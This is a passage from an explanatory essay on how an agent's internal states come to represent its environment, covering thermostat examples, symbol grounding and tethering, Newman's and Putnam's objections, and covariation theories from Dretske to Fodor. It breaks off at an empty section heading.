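# How an agent's internal states come to represent its environment: tethering, accuracy and ecological accounts of cognition

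## Internal states, content and accuracy

Animals, people, robots and control devices act on their environments partly because of their internal states. A rat's brain activity changes as the rat runs through a maze, and a self-driving car's memory changes when its cameras pick up a road sign. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists often describe such states as representations, meaning that they stand for something, usually something outside the agent. This description helps them explain why behaviour suits its surroundings, but it also raises an old puzzle. When a pedestrian steps out of the way of a taxi, the taxi is in the road and the pedestrian's mental state is somewhere inside the body. As Martínez remarks in *Mental Representation* (2025), someone still has to explain how that state can be about the taxi.

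### A thermostat beside a lamp

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tried out the puzzle on a thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat turns the heat off when the temperature is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the temperature is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, namely that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, or that its temperature is fine. He granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and he made the ascription partly as a provocation. But it is easy to see what the ascription involves because the device is so simple.

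Suppose someone moves the sensor next to a lamp that stays on and warms the air around it by six degrees. The owner has set the dial to 20°C. The heat comes on when the sensor reaches 19 and goes off when it reaches 21, as the rule requires, but the room swings between 13 and 15. An engineer would find nothing to repair. The device is never in its "too hot" and "too cold" states at once, each state follows from the sensor reading, and each leads to the right switching. This is an ordinary problem. Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency* advises householders to keep thermostats away from lamps and televisions. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and will leave the bed too cold.

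The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical state that carries it, such as the curvature of the two-metal strip in many thermostats. The *content* is what the state is about, or how it presents things as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares content in this sense to the contents of a newspaper story, as opposed to the contents of a bucket. Vehicle and content can vary separately. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the example of the letters "barn", which mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish.

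The *accuracy condition* is how the environment must be for the state to be correct. With the dial at 20, the "too hot" state is correct only if the room is at 21 or more. If the room is at 15, the condition fails and the state is a *misrepresentation*. The action is a *success* if the room ends up near 20 degrees.

Accuracy and success usually go together, and much psychological explanation relies on this. As Shea describes it, correct representations are used to explain successful behaviour, and misrepresentations to explain failure. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is. If they misrepresent its position, a rat looking for food sets off in the wrong direction and does not reach it.

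Accuracy and success do not always go together. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was cold. Both thermostats' states were accurate, but a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. A device can also succeed with inaccurate states. Suppose the owner of the thermostat by the lamp is cold and turns the dial up to 26. The heat now comes on with the room at 19 and goes off with the room at 21. The owner is comfortable because the error in the dial setting cancels the error caused by the lamp, although the device enters its "too hot" state in a room six degrees cooler than that state's accuracy condition requires.

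### The loop of sensing and acting

Each of these faults occurs at a different point in the cycle that embodied cognition researchers call the sensorimotor loop. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) traces the idea to the "function-circle" that the biologist Jakob von Uexküll drew in 1934. *Higher coordination with less control* (2009) describes the loop with four variables at each time step $t$: the state of the world $W_t$, the sensor state $S_t$, the memory or internal state $M_t$, and the action $A_t$.

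- **Sensing.** The world produces a sensor state with probability $\gamma(s \mid w)$. Noise can enter here.
- **Internal update.** The new sensor state and the previous internal state together produce the new internal state.
- **Action.** The internal state determines what the agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing.
- **Environmental change.** The action and the old state of the world together produce a new one, with probability $\beta(w' \mid w, a)$, and the agent senses again.

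Some authors start the cycle at a different point. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), for example, the agent acts before it receives sensor input, but this is only a difference in convention. In either version, the agent and environment form one closed system, in which each partly determines what the other does next.

The lamp interferes with the step from world to sensor, whereas McCarthy's stuck valve interfered with the step from action to world. McCarthy also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, so its internal state no longer controls the furnace. He still wanted to say that this thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since the description may help someone repair it.

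The loop also shows why checking the device's insides could not reveal the error. The internal update depends on $S_t$ and never directly on $W_t$. A room at 21 degrees without a lamp and a room at 15 degrees with one put the sensor in the same state, so the same internal state and action follow. Shea regards this as one of the most puzzling features of representation in general. Whether a state is correct depends on facts outside the organism that seem to make no difference to how the organism processes it, yet its correctness is supposed to explain what happens.

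### Status, content and accuracy

Calling the thermostat's state inaccurate assumes that the state represents something and that it represents the room's temperature. Philosophers treat these as separate problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the *representational status question*, what makes a state a representation at all, from the *content-determination question*, what gives it its particular content. Both questions must be answered before anyone can ask whether the state is accurate, which is then a matter of measurement.

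Theorists mostly agree about extreme cases of what counts as a representation, but not about the cases in between. Martínez reports that many would deny that river pebbles represent anything and would accept that some activity in the brain's visual pathways probably does. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls and the chemical signalling of bacteria fall into a large disputed area. The number of rings in a tree is a good guide to its age for onlookers, but nothing in the tree responds to the rings. Some theorists therefore require a consumer, a part of the system that uses the state. The thermostat's strip has a consumer, the switch that controls the furnace, but a theorist with stricter standards would still deny that the strip represents anything.

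It is harder to say what the thermostat's state represents. The strip bends because of the air that touches it, and that air really was at 21 degrees. The thermostat by the lamp was right if its state is about that air, but wrong if it is about the room. Nothing in the strip determines which it is about. If a state represented whatever causes it, error would be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and comes to believe that a cat is there. If causes fix content, the fox is among the things her belief is about, so the belief means "a cat or a small fox" and is true. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's state would mean "the room is hot or there is a lamp nearby", and no placement of the sensor could make it false.

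Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and many of them hold that a state which cannot misrepresent does not represent. That requirement links the questions of status and content, and not everyone thinks they should be separated. Shea, for example, offers accounts meant to answer both at once. Separating them is still useful for describing disputes, because two people may agree that a brain area represents something but disagree about what it represents.

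### Information, usefulness, format and use

People disagree partly because they use the word "representation" for different purposes. In *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) identify four aspects of representation that different fields combine in different ways, rather than attempting a single definition. They illustrate these aspects with a rat looking for food in a maze.

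The rat's internal states *carry information* about a feature of the maze if they depend on it statistically. The amount of information is usually measured as mutual information, in bits. Some states may carry information about where the food is, others about the texture of the walls. The information is *useful* if it is relevant to the rat's goals. Texture is irrelevant to solving the maze, but it matters if the rat wants a good place to climb out.

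The information is in a *usable format* if some later stage of processing could extract it. Neuroscientists often test for this with a linear decoder, which tries to estimate a feature from a weighted sum of neural activity. Signals leaving the retina contain useful information about the identity of the object in view, but the format is not usable because the information is so tangled that further processing has to make it explicit. Wall texture that a decoder reads easily is in a usable format but is not useful information. A state is *actually used* if it has a causal effect on later processing or on behaviour. Some group of cells could carry the position of the food, which is relevant and easy to decode, without influencing which way the rat turns.

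Baker and colleagues build three levels out of these aspects.

| Level | What counts as a representation | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that carries information about something | States that depend on food location or on wall texture |
| 2. Usable | A state whose information is relevant to a goal, in a usable format, or both | Food location that a linear decoder can extract |
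| 3. Used | A state that actually influences processing or behaviour | Whichever states affect the rat's route |

Each level requires different evidence. Correlation is enough for Level 1. For Level 2, the researcher must also assume a task and a decoder. Level 3 usually requires intervention. For example, experimenters can manipulate a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain and change the monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is drifting.

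Whether something counts as an error also depends on the level. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach left for an object on the right. But their visual system still carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so Level 1 gives no grounds for calling this misrepresentation. The same is true of the thermostat by the lamp. Its sensor always reads six degrees above room temperature, so anyone who knew about the lamp could work out the room temperature from the reading. At Level 2, a task supplies a standard for error. A brain area that responds to faces may also respond to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. If the area's task is to find other people, that response is a mistake.

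At Level 3, researchers start from a particular failed action and look for the state that produced it. Baker and colleagues add the possibility of *misuse*, in which the state contains the right information but the rest of the system acts on it wrongly. They apply this to the prism glasses, but it applies equally well to the lamp. The fault could lie in the strip's curvature or in a switch that does not correct for the lamp, depending on what one assumes the strip is for.

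The authors stress that they are not ranking the levels, since each serves different research. Level 1 suits research on how the layers of a neural network transform their input. Level 2 can include activity in a rodent's hippocampus that traces a route the animal has never run. This activity may help the animal plan, although it does not reflect the animal's present situation. Level 3 suits explaining what an animal did, but it excludes a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and cannot yet understand.

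The stricter levels have their own weaknesses. Level 2 cannot settle disagreements about what an animal's task is. Even a proven causal role can leave a state's content open. Biologists identified the part of a frog's brain that drives its strikes at prey decades ago, but they still dispute whether activity there represents food or small moving objects. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their publications, and none did the opposite. Their caution in print is understandable, but calling a state inaccurate requires more than Level 1, because information alone sets no standard of accuracy.

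An agent's internal state and its environment are connected in a loop, from environment to state to action and back, and different bodies of work study different parts of it. The debate over grounding (connecting symbols to what they stand for) and tethering (partial links that narrow what a system's states can be about) concerns how far the organization of internal states can determine their content without this loop. Research on covariation examines the path from environment to state. Teleosemantics, which derives content from biological or other functions, supplies a standard of accuracy. Researchers use evolutionary models and experiments that break particular ties to study when tracking the environment benefits an agent and which ties matter. Control theory, ecological psychology and the study of heuristics address the path from state to action and how little the state may need to contain.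 In trained neural networks, language models and the agents built on them, researchers can inspect and alter the internal states directly.

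## Why self-consistency leaves meaning open, and what tethering adds

Inspecting the thermostat beside the lamp did not reveal whether its state was about the room or the air touching the strip. But a thermostat has very little inside it to inspect. A computer program can hold thousands of symbols and rules for combining them, and the psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that even this much organisation would not fix what the symbols mean.

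### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad was writing about the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. The symbols have arbitrary shapes, as words do, and explicit rules combine and rearrange them by shape alone. People can interpret the results as statements about horses or chess positions, but this doesn't affect what the system does. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, and looking those up leads to still more. An adult who speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, much as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have neither, and Harnad thought the task would be impossible for them, as it would be for a purely symbolic mind.

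Definitions can all agree with one another without establishing what they mean. Stuart Armstrong's *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* gives the example of an encyclopaedia in a script that nobody can read any more. Its marks, and the amount of information in them as measured in bits, are the same as when people could read it, but nobody can learn facts from it until someone finds a key.

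Jerry Fodor and others replied that symbols have meaning when the system has the right connections to the world. Harnad answered that this assumes away the hard part, since picking out horses from everything else in view is a large part of what a mind does. He proposed building the connection up from the senses.

Harnad's proposal starts with *iconic representations*, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. A system can judge how alike two horses look by laying one icon over another and measuring the mismatch. It cannot yet tell which icons are of horses, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. For that it needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. Some of the detectors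 for these features may be innate, but the system must learn most of them. Harnad suggested using a neural network that receives icons together with feedback about their names, and adjusts the weight of each feature until it names them correctly. "Horse" can then be the name of whatever the detector picks out.

Finally, *symbolic representations* combine the names. A system with detectors for horses and for stripes can store "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and could then recognise a zebra without ever having seen one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Most words therefore need no detector of their own. Harnad later repeated the point in *Vector Grounding?*, saying that once enough words are grounded directly, language can ground the rest.

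### Structure first, then links

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman had already taken the opposite approach to Harnad's in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), and he later replied to Harnad directly in the slides *Getting meaning off the ground* (2002). In them he classed symbol grounding as a form of concept empiricism, the doctrine that every concept either comes from experience of its instances or is defined in terms of concepts that do. Sloman thought that a theory's structure gives its concepts much of their meaning before any experience of their instances.

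His example is projective geometry, in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. Somebody who had never seen a line could still work out a good deal about what "line" might mean, because most collections of things do not satisfy both axioms. But more than one does. Logicians call an assignment of objects and relations to the symbols a *model* if it makes all the axioms true. If "point" and "line" change places, and "meet in" and "lie on" change with them, each axiom turns into the other. So for every model there is another in which the points are lines and the lines are points.

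Sloman described two ways to narrow the remaining possible meanings. One is to add axioms that do not merely repeat the old ones. The other is to link some of the symbols to the world through sensing and action, which he called *tethering*. Not every symbol needs its own link. People refer to Julius Caesar and the interior of the sun without sensing either, and in 1985 Sloman wrote that a system of symbols may touch reality "only at relatively scattered points". He imagined one program with cameras, mechanical arms and a text terminal, and another with nearly all the same internal machinery but only the terminal. He argued that the second program could think about the same world, in the way that paleontologists think about prehistory. Without any causal link to that world, however, he thought it could have thoughts about some possible world resembling ours, but none about the Tower of London.

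Harnad and Sloman are closer than the slides suggest. Sloman cites newborn deer, which run with the herd soon after birth, as animals that have concepts before experience, but Harnad allowed for innate detectors. Both also held that most words need no direct link. They differ over how those words get their meaning. In Harnad's scheme, they are defined by combining grounded words, as "zebra" is. Sloman pointed out that many scientific terms can't be defined this way. For example, "mass" in Einstein's physics can't be defined in Newton's terms, and physicists came to understand it by learning the theory in which it occurs. Sloman has the better case here, but he accepted that his account leaves some ambiguity. A term that gets its meaning from a theory is only as definite as the theory and its links make it, and in his view causal links reduce the ambiguity but never remove it.

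### Four tokens and a compass

Suppose a robot has four internal tokens, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and its memory records only which of them are next to each other: *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, *c* and *d*, and *d* and *a*. The tokens form a ring, and so do the four compass directions. Of the 24 ways to match the tokens one-to-one with the directions, eight match neighbouring tokens with neighbouring directions. Token *a* can go with any of the four directions and *b* with either neighbour of that direction, which leaves only one place for each of the other two tokens. A link between *a* and one particular direction would therefore reduce the eight matchings to two.

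| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | east | south | west |
| north | west | south | east |
| east | south | west | north |
| east | north | west | south |
| south | west | north | east |
| south | east | north | west |
| west | north | east | south |
| west | south | east | north |

The robot's memory is equally consistent under all eight matchings. If an engineer adds a compass sensor that activates *a* whenever the robot faces north, only two matchings remain, and they are mirror images, with *b* as east in one and west in the other. If *b* is also tied to east, one matching remains, in which *c* is south and *d* is west, although neither is directly tied to a direction.

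If the engineer had tied *c* to south instead of tying *b* to east, two matchings would still remain, because *c* is opposite *a* in the ring and was already south in both. A tether helps only where the structure leaves something open, so the number of tethers is a poor guide to how definite a system's states are. Structure can also replace tethers. If the memory recorded which token comes next *clockwise*, the mirror images would be ruled out, only four matchings would preserve the structure, and tying *a* to north would be enough to settle which one is right.

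### Where the candidates come from

The count of eight depends on assuming that the tokens stand for compass directions and that "next to" stands for being a quarter-turn apart. The seasons also form a ring, as do four people around a table, and nothing in the robot's memory rules out the tokens standing for either of these instead.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more damaging version of this problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued the year before that science can describe only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman objected that this is hardly any knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains, any collection with the right number of things can have a given structure. This is because logicians usually treat a relation as a set of pairs, and any set of pairs counts, however arbitrary.

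For example, one unusual relation holds between north and south, south and east, east and west, and west and north, and between no other directions, so it forms a ring. Any four objects can form three different rings, and eight matchings preserve each one. If "next to" can stand for any of the three, the structure rules out none of the 24 matchings. Tethering two tokens does not solve the problem, because with *a* tied to north and *b* to east, *c* could still stand for south or west. If the candidates are not limited to directions, *c* could also stand for some other kind of object.

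William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman developed the objection in 1985 in a form that bears directly on tethering. Take a theory $\Pi$ with observational terms $O$ and theoretical terms $T$. Leave the observational terms alone and replace each theoretical term with a variable. The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*:

$$\exists X\ \Pi(O, X)$$

Here $X$ stands for all the variables together. The sentence means that some things, properties or relations, whatever they may be, stand to one another and to the observations as the theory requires. A tethered system is much the same, except that its $O$ terms are linked to the world while its $T$ terms get their meaning from their place in the structure. Demopoulos and Friedman showed that if the theory is consistent and its observational consequences are true, the Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains the right number of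 objects. A robot with no false observations could then hardly be wrong about atoms, however bad its physics, because its untethered states would have almost no accuracy conditions that they could fail to meet.

Hilary Putnam extended the problem to words that seem to have firm links to things in the world. He considered a shuffle, $\pi$, that pairs every object in the world with some object, so that cats are paired with cherries, and he reinterpreted every word to match. "Tibbles" now refers to $\pi(\text{Tibbles})$, "cat" applies to whatever the cats are paired with, and so on for every other name and relation. Every sentence, including "Tibbles is a cat", is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* stresses that Putnam did not believe that "cat" might mean cherries. He was trying to show that metaphysical realism,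 roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone thinks about it, leads to absurdity. Putnam's *Models and Reality* uses a theorem of mathematical logic to reach a similar conclusion, that everything speakers do with a language, including their observations, is not enough to fix a unique interpretation.

A realist therefore has to explain what makes one interpretation the intended one, beyond the fact that it fits every observation and theoretical constraint (Khlentzos 2025, *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*). The most obvious answer is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this was just more theory, since "cause" is another word and the shuffle changes what it refers to as well.

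Critics accuse Putnam of begging the question, and the robot helps show why. Writing "north causes *a*" into its memory would add one more string to interpret, whereas fitting a compass sensor changes what happens inside the robot when it turns. The causal answer relies on the causal connection itself, not on a sentence about it, so reinterpreting the sentence does not affect it. The critics seem right, but a state has many causes, and the causal answer does not settle which of them the state is about, which is the disjunction problem again.

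David Lewis gave a different answer, which van Fraassen (1997) discusses in *Putnam's Paradox*. Lewis held that some classes are natural and others arbitrary, and that an interpretation using arbitrary ones is not a serious candidate. Being a quarter-turn apart is a natural relation, unlike the peculiar ring. A similar restriction would block Newman's objection, but Demopoulos pointed out that scientific theories can make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi preferred to strengthen the language with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". Yudell (2010) argued in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this works only with the kind of restriction they had rejected.

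Melia and Saatsi also noticed that some words, such as "extended", apply to both observable and unobservable things. If those words keep their usual meaning, the theory makes claims about unobservable things that could be false. Demopoulos disputes how much this adds, but the idea suggests a practical remedy for the robot. An engineer can tether the relation as well as the tokens, for instance by making a quarter-turn the action that moves the robot between neighbouring states. "Next to" then means the same for *c* and *d* as it does for *a* and *b*.

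Some philosophers accept more of Newman's conclusion but deny that it is fatal. Ioannis Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that structural knowledge is informative and may be the most anyone can hope for. Sebastian Lutz, in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, people know only that some relations or other fit the theory, which tells them little more than how many things there are. On the second, they know a great deal, because they know how the relations between objects are structured, though not which object is which. The robot with eight matchings is close to the second case, but only because the example supplied the directions and the relation between them.

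### Dennett's thermostat

Daniel Dennett applied similar reasoning to a whole device in its surroundings. He argued in *True Believers* (1981) that an ordinary thermostat cannot really have beliefs about heat or boilers, because the same mechanism, attached to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K about it.

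Dennett then adds connections. He gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. These additions require more internal machinery and make the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. The set of satisfactory models gets smaller until a single interpretation is dictated "practically (but never in principle)". Dennett credits McCarthy with an analogy from codebreaking, where a longer coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated decipherings will both work.

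Dennett and Sloman agree that meaning comes in degrees and that some indeterminacy always remains. But Sloman considers which interpretations the symbols allow, while Dennett asks in what other surroundings the device would still work. Dennett's test deals more easily with Newman's peculiar relations, since an arbitrary set of pairs cannot warm a sensor or deliver fuel. It does not help against Putnam's shuffle, which changes the interpretation but not the device or the room. It also cannot distinguish the boiler in the cellar from an identical boiler on a duplicate Earth. In that case Dennett relies on the actual connection, and says that the belief is about the boiler the thermostat is attached to.

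They also disagree about how much the device's insides matter. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it reliably predicts its behaviour. Sloman thought it risky to rely on behaviour alone. A huge lookup table could pass a test if its programmer had foreseen every question, then fail on one that nobody had anticipated. *True Believers* partly answers this objection by arguing that the number of cases a device must handle explodes as its abilities grow, so a finite machine could hardly cope by listing them. Versatile behaviour is then good evidence of an economical internal system of representation, though Dennett treats this as an empirical bet.

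Suppose the thermostat beside the lamp is given Dennett's eye, which detects shivering. The strip is at 21 degrees, but the room is at 15 and the people in it are shivering. If both signals are about the room, they conflict, and the conflict is new evidence that one of them is wrong. But shivering is a good sign of a cold room only if people shiver mostly because they are cold. An occupant shivering from a fever would make the eye's signal wrong, just as the lamp's heat makes the strip's signal wrong.

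## Covariation between internal states and the environment

The curve of a thermostat's metal strip and the shivering of people in a room are both evidence of the temperature because both vary with it. Philosophers call this statistical dependence *covariation*, and several have tried to base a theory of content on it. Covariation is fairly easy to measure, but the measure doesn't account for misrepresentation.

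### A detector with its labels reversed

Suppose an environment is hot half the time and cold half the time, and a detector has two internal states, labelled "hot" and "cold". In each condition the detector is right 90% of the time. The *mutual information* between the environment $W$ and the internal state $M$ is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(W;M)=\sum_{w,m}p(w,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(w\mid m)}{p(w)}$$

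The fraction compares how probable a condition is given the detector's state with how probable it was beforehand. When the detector is right, the probability of the actual condition has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and the logarithm is 0.848. When it is wrong, that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and the logarithm is −2.322. The average is

$$0.9\times 0.848+0.1\times(-2.322)\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

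out of the one bit needed to remove all uncertainty.

If the detector's labels are swapped, it still carries 0.53 bits, because the formula contains only probabilities. But an agent that trusts the labels will now be wrong 90% of the time. A detector that is always wrong carries a full bit, as much as one that is always right, while one that is right half the time carries no information. A detector can also be accurate without being informative. If the environment is hot 90% of the time and the detector is stuck on "hot", it is right 90% of the time but carries no information.

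The prism glasses in Baker and colleagues' example have the same effect as the swapped labels, because they shift each location to another without merging any two. Someone who learned to correct for the glasses would stop making mistakes without gaining any information. Information therefore depends on how well the internal states separate the conditions of the environment, whereas accuracy also depends on which condition each state is supposed to stand for.

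Scarantino points out in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that mutual information is also symmetric. A room carries exactly as much information about its thermometer as the thermometer carries about the room, but few people would say that the room represents the thermometer.

### Dretske's requirement of certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to derive content from covariation in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Mutual information was of limited use to him because it is an average over many signals, and he wanted to know what a particular signal carries. In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he remarked that there is no meaningful average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married. He proposed that a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$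 exactly when

$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F\mid k)<1$$

Here $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A receiver who learns that John is at neither the gym nor the office can conclude that he is at the bar only if they already know it is the only other place he could be.

Dretske insisted on certainty because any lower threshold would break rules he thought information must obey. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is brown, and so carry both pieces of information. But the probability that it is a brown dog could be as low as 0.82, so the signal might not carry that information. Dretske also held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy preserves the text. With each link at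 0.91, the probability of A given C may be only 0.83, which is below the threshold. Finally, he wanted information to be good enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

By this standard the 90% detector never carries the information that the environment is hot, although it carries 0.53 bits of mutual information. Ordinary instruments seem to fail this standard too, since a spring can always weaken or break. Dretske replied that engineers work out what an instrument transmits by holding some conditions fixed, such as the stiffness of the spring, and that the mere possibility of these *channel conditions* changing does not count.

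This reply oddly implies that, in the thermostat beside the lamp, a strip at 21 degrees carries the information that the room is at 15. The lamp stays on, so it is as stable as the spring, and with the lamp there, a strip at 21 guarantees a room at 15. The strip cannot carry the information that the room is at 21, because that is false, and Dretske held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. So if a state's content were simply the information it carries, no state could misrepresent anything.

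Dretske explained misrepresentation by distinguishing a type of state from its instances. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, even where a careless map-maker has coloured dry land blue. He thought learning gives brain states a similar role. A child learns, through examples and corrections, to enter a certain state when a bird is present. If an aeroplane later triggers that state, this instance does not carry the information that a bird is present. But it belongs to a type that developed to carry that information, so the child has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

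In the book chapter *Covariance III*, Robert Cummins objected that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so there may be no period when the state is a flawless indicator. The account also leaves out innate representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a more damaging objection from Jerry Fodor. An aeroplane passing just before the lessons ended would also have triggered the child's state, so the child might just as well have learned "bird or aeroplane". The theory cannot appeal to the fact that the teacher meant "bird", because it is supposed to explain where meaning comes from. Dretske later relied on function to supply the standard.

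Other philosophers kept Dretske's use of probability but dropped his requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino argues that it rules out most of the signals that animals and people depend on. A doorbell is good evidence of a visitor even though children sometimes ring it and run away. On his account, a signal carries information about something if it raises or lowers that thing's probability relative to background data, however probable the thing ends up being. An alarm call that raises the probability of an eagle from 1% to 20% carries information about eagles, even though there is probably no eagle.

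This allows a signal to occur without the thing it carries information about. But the same call also changes the probability of frightened monkeys, circling shadows and much else, so a theory of content still needs a way to determine which of these things the call represents.

### A horse in poor light

Suppose that dogs regularly trigger a certain brain state, and that a horse in poor light occasionally triggers it too. The horse causes an error only if the state means "dog" and not "dog or horse in poor light". Covariation seems to favour the second meaning, which is the wrong one, because the state indicates the disjunction more reliably than it indicates a dog. This is the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) use this case in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to question strong claims about what trained networks represent.

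Covariation accounts also face a *distance problem*. Light reflected from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the brain state, so the state covaries with the dog, the light and the image. If the state represents the image, the horse caused no error, because an image of the right sort was on the retina.

One response is to say that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light. This excludes the horse but not the retinal image, which also causes the state in good light. It also leaves open whether the state's content is "dog" or "dog in good light".

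Another response is to pick the candidate with the strongest statistical connection to the state, though there is more than one way to measure this. On Robert Rupert's theory, the state represents the kind of thing that is most likely to trigger it when the agent meets it. If dogs trigger the state in 90% of encounters and horses in 2%, it represents dogs rather than horses. It also represents dogs rather than "dog or horse", because the rate for that combined category must lie between the two. When a horse in poor light triggers the state, this therefore counts as an error, as it should. But by the same rule, the retinal image is a better candidate than the dog, because a dog can trigger the state only by producing such an image and does not always produce one.

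On the opposite rule, a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state has occurred. A dog can then be more probable than any particular retinal image, since dogs trigger the state through many different images. But "dog or horse" is always more probable than "dog". Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined eight basic theories of this kind and 240 combinations of them, and proved that none solves both problems. They did find a formula, using squared probabilities, that solves both, but it fails on a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem and they do not recommend it. Rupert might avoid the difficulty by restricting his theory to natural kinds, to which retinal images arguably do not belong, but the restriction would then be solving a problem that the probabilities cannot.

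An internal state also shares more mutual information with nearby causes than with distant ones. Suppose the detector contains a sensor that matches the environment 90% of the time, and an internal state that matches the sensor 90% of the time, with independent errors. The internal state then carries 0.53 bits about the sensor but only 0.32 bits about the environment, which it matches 82% of the time.

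### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to compare the causal connections with one another instead of measuring their strength. Horses trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, he thought, whereas dogs would trigger it even if horses did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for a state to mean "dog":

- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, it does so only because dogs do, and dogs do not depend on it in the same way.
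- This dependence holds at the present time, whatever the order in which the connections arose.

The last condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell came to make them salivate only because food already did, but salivation does not mean food.

In the horse case, Fodor needs it to be true that horses would not trigger the state if dogs did not, but that dogs might still trigger it if horses did not. In *Covariance II*, the preceding chapter of his book, Cummins tested a similar pair of claims about mice and shrews by asking how each connection might fail. Both animals trigger the state by looking a certain way, so the connections could break in three places.

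| What changes | Do dogs trigger the state? | Do horses in poor light? |
|---|---|---|
| A doglike look no longer triggers the state | No | No |
| Dogs no longer look doglike | No | Yes |
| Horses no longer look doglike in poor light | Yes | No |

Fodor gets the answers he needs by assessing the claim about dogs with the first row and the claim about horses with the third. If he used the second row for dogs, horses would still trigger the state, and the dependence would disappear. Cummins admitted he had no decisive objection to using different rows, but he doubted that such a contrived comparison could explain why the state means what it does.

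Fodor could say that in each case we should imagine the smallest change that breaks the connection. This is fairly convincing for horses, because better lighting would be enough to stop the mistakes. It is less convincing when errors are harder to avoid, as in an example from *A Theory of Reference*, one of Putnam's Gifford Lectures. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier", and nobody could avoid ever being fooled without extraordinary powers of detection. A smaller change might be for the word to mean something else, but then real soldiers would not cause its use either, so the dependence would run both ways.

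Even if the account gives the right answer about horses, it is unclear why their ability to cause the "dog" state should depend on dogs' ability to cause it. The state is a pattern of brain activity, and an electrode could produce it whether or not dogs could. Explaining the dependence by saying that the viewer mistakes horses for dogs already assumes that the state means "dog".

The distance problem also arises for Fodor's theory. If a certain retinal image stopped triggering the state, dogs that act through that image would stop triggering it too, but the image would still trigger the state if dogs came to look different. The dog's connection to the state therefore depends on the image's, so the theory implies that the state represents the image rather than the dog. When dogs act through many images, sounds and smells, there may be no connection on which the others depend, and the theory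 then assigns the state no content. Fodor gave two reasons for thinking that his theory avoided contents such as retinal images, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) disputed them in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

### Causes and correlations

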